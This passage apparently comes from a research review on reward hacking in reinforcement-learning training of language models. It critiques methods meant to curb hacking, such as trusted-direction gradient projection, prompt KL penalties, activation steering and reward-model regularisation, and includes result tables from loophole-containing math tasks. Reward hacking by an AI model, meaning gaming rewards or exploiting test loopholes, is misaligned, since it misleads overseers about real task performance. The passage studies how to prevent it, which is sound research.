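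Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that involve making a target number from three or four given numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards than the rank-one version, but test accuracy differed only slightly. They conclude that the discarded components had fitted the reward on the training problems without improving general ability. A smaller update cannot explain this result, because the rank-one update is stretched back to the original size.

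Their conclusion depends on how often the model saw each problem. If training made less than one pass through the data, every batch was new, so the model had no chance to memorise particular problems. The gap between reward and accuracy would then need another explanation. The reward might include points for correct formatting, for instance, or the model might do worse for a few steps after each replacement.

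Ye and colleagues also took five trained models and, once, after training, discarded all but the leading component of their updates. In four of the models, scores fell by about 4 points on a safety benchmark and about 3 on a general-knowledge test. The fifth, whose update came partly from SFT, improved on both. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded components protect other abilities, and they do not recommend the procedure as a training method.

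Enlarging the leading component might have caused this damage instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3% on the safety benchmark, a reasoning model from the same family scored 77.4%, and the rank-one version of that reasoning model scored 73.2%. If the reasoning model started from the Instruct version, removing the whole update would restore the score to 78.3%. In that case, the original abilities needed protection only from the enlarged leading component. Testing the leading component at its original size would help settle this.

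Ye and colleagues also argue that the leading component matters because the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix. But the total update combines gradients from many tokens over many steps, so it need not have a low rank. They found that its effective rank remained substantial.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model starts to hack when its updates turn away from the directions in which it learned the task. To test this, the researchers compared the leading output direction of the total weight change at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with hacking, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some individual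 layers was below 0.1.

This comparison does not show that the turn comes before hacking. Ordinary training reached a near-maximum reward through hacking within about 50 steps, so the second measurement came after the model had learned to hack. A model that learned a second legitimate skill might turn in the same way.

The proposed remedy, trusted-direction projection, starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. The leading output directions of the resulting weight change become the trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps only the parts of each gradient that lie along these directions, weighted by their relative singular values. For example, suppose a layer has three outputs, the trusted directions are the first two, and their singular values are 3 and 1. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the method turns a gradient of (2, 4, 6) into (1.5,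 1, 0).

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, then measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. They compared their method with gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
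|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference after two passes is large, but it may not last. If the stated batch size counts responses, two passes take about 190 steps. Deng and colleagues report that the runs with five and ten directions avoided hacking until about step 200, so the last column may show those runs just before hacking began. The run with one direction did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps.

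The projection also shrinks the gradient, whose length falls from 7.5 to 1.8 in the example with three outputs. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform reduction in the gradient, so the weight updates may not shrink as much. Gradient regularisation failed, which suggests that limiting gradients is not enough, but Deng and colleagues did not match the methods for total weight change. They also did not test random directions. If five random directions delayed hacking as well as five trusted ones, the benefit would come from restricting the update, not from the clean data. They did not measure the effective rank of hidden states.

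### Constraining how a model represents the prompt

A language model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, but discards these predictions when it generates an answer. Reinforcement learning normally scores only the response, so the predictions on the prompt can drift. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) introduces prompt KL regularisation, which penalises drift from the reference model's predictions on the prompt without constraining the response.

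In three tasks, the penalty kept reward hacking below 3% of responses, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved. The penalty worked without changes to the reward or the environment.

Two further experiments suggest that the model's representation of the prompt affects whether it hacks. In the first, the researchers changed the model's activations while it processed either the prompt or the response. Steering on the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering on the response. In the second, they swapped prompt activations between models, which could transfer hacking to one model or reduce it in another. Neither experiment changed the weights, so a smaller weight update cannot explain the results.

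This need not contradict the arithmetic experiment in the previous section, where a probe on the last prompt token did little better than chance at predicting which of a model's responses would be hacks. If training gives a model a similar tendency to hack on every prompt, its prompt activations could cause the hacking without helping a probe predict when it will occur.

The training result could still come from a smaller update. The same weights process the prompt and generate the response, so a penalty on the prompt may restrict changes to both. Applying an equally strong penalty to unrelated text would show whether penalizing the prompt specifically matters. The method also does not hold effective rank constant, because the penalty applies to output probabilities, and hidden states in the middle layers can change in many ways without changing those probabilities.

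Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) also steer activations in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, in settings that include long texts and software tool use. They found steering directions in three ways: by comparing labelled responses, by gradient optimisation, and by recording activations while models referred to written rules against reward hacking. Their method adjusts the steering as the model runs, so it disturbs the hidden states less than adding one fixed vector throughout. It substantially reduced hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in coding tasks also worked in other domains.

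Wu and Tang instead use their shortcut direction during training. They penalise responses whose shortcut score is above the group's average, but do not reward those below it, because rewarding them might teach the model to lower the score without behaving better.

### Protecting a reward model's hidden states

Reward models can also lose useful features during fine-tuning. The layer that gives the score usually replaces the original output layer and starts with random weights, so its early gradients can distort the hidden states beneath it. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the reward model keeps its original output layer as well and continues to train on text generation:

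$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

Both layers use the same hidden states, so the second term helps keep those states useful for writing text. The simplest version trains the original layer to make the chosen responses more likely.

The table gives the accuracy of reward models built from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. Only the first of the three tests uses data similar to the training data. The frozen model keeps the original hidden states, and only a new scoring network on top of them is trained.

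| Reward model | Similar data (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40,000 comparisons** | | | |
| Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three-model ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With text generation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| **400,000 comparisons** | | | |
| Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three-model ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
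| With text generation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Text generation helped most on HHH-Alignment, which tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its gains on the other two tests were larger when there was less training data. Rui Yang and colleagues report that it also reduced over-optimisation, both in choosing the best of several responses from a language model and in training one with PPO. A larger reward model replaced human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

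The frozen model did worst in all six comparisons, so changing the hidden states as little as possible is not the best strategy. An intermediate amount of change might still explain the gain, and ordinary training with a lower learning rate would test this. The results do not show that text generation preserved effective rank, because the experiments measured the reward model's accuracy, not the distribution of its hidden states.

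### Whether a smaller change would do as well

Keeping a model close to its starting point reduces some kinds of hacking, but it can also prevent useful learning. In *ODIN* (2024), a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the SFT model, stopped responses from growing too long but also made the model win fewer comparisons. A geometric method is therefore useful only if it gives a better trade-off than a well-tuned KL penalty. By that standard, the evidence for RoPO is mixed, and the penalties on the common-mode offset gave no clear gain in answer quality over an SFT term alone.

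In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that more than the total amount of change matters. They repeatedly replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. In theory, $k$ such rounds multiply the probability of a response with reward $r$ by $e^{kr/\beta}$ before rescaling, so a single round with penalty weight $\beta/k$ has the same optimum.

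In their experiment, the two procedures reached similar scores on the reward model, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was much higher with the repeated replacements. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. According to their theory, a reward model is more accurate around flat optima, where small changes to the weights have little effect, and gradient regularisation steers training towards such regions. This explanation does not involve the rank of the hidden states.

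The effect of a penalty also depends on which change it measures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared penalties on changes in a policy's action probabilities with penalties on changes in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The two measures can differ greatly over a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Penalising changes in situations and actions gave a higher true reward in every environment tested than the usual penalty on action probabilities, which was hard to tune in some of them. Two training runs can therefore be equally far from the starting model by one measure but not by another, so a fair test of a geometric method would have to match the runs on both KL divergence and the size of the weight update.
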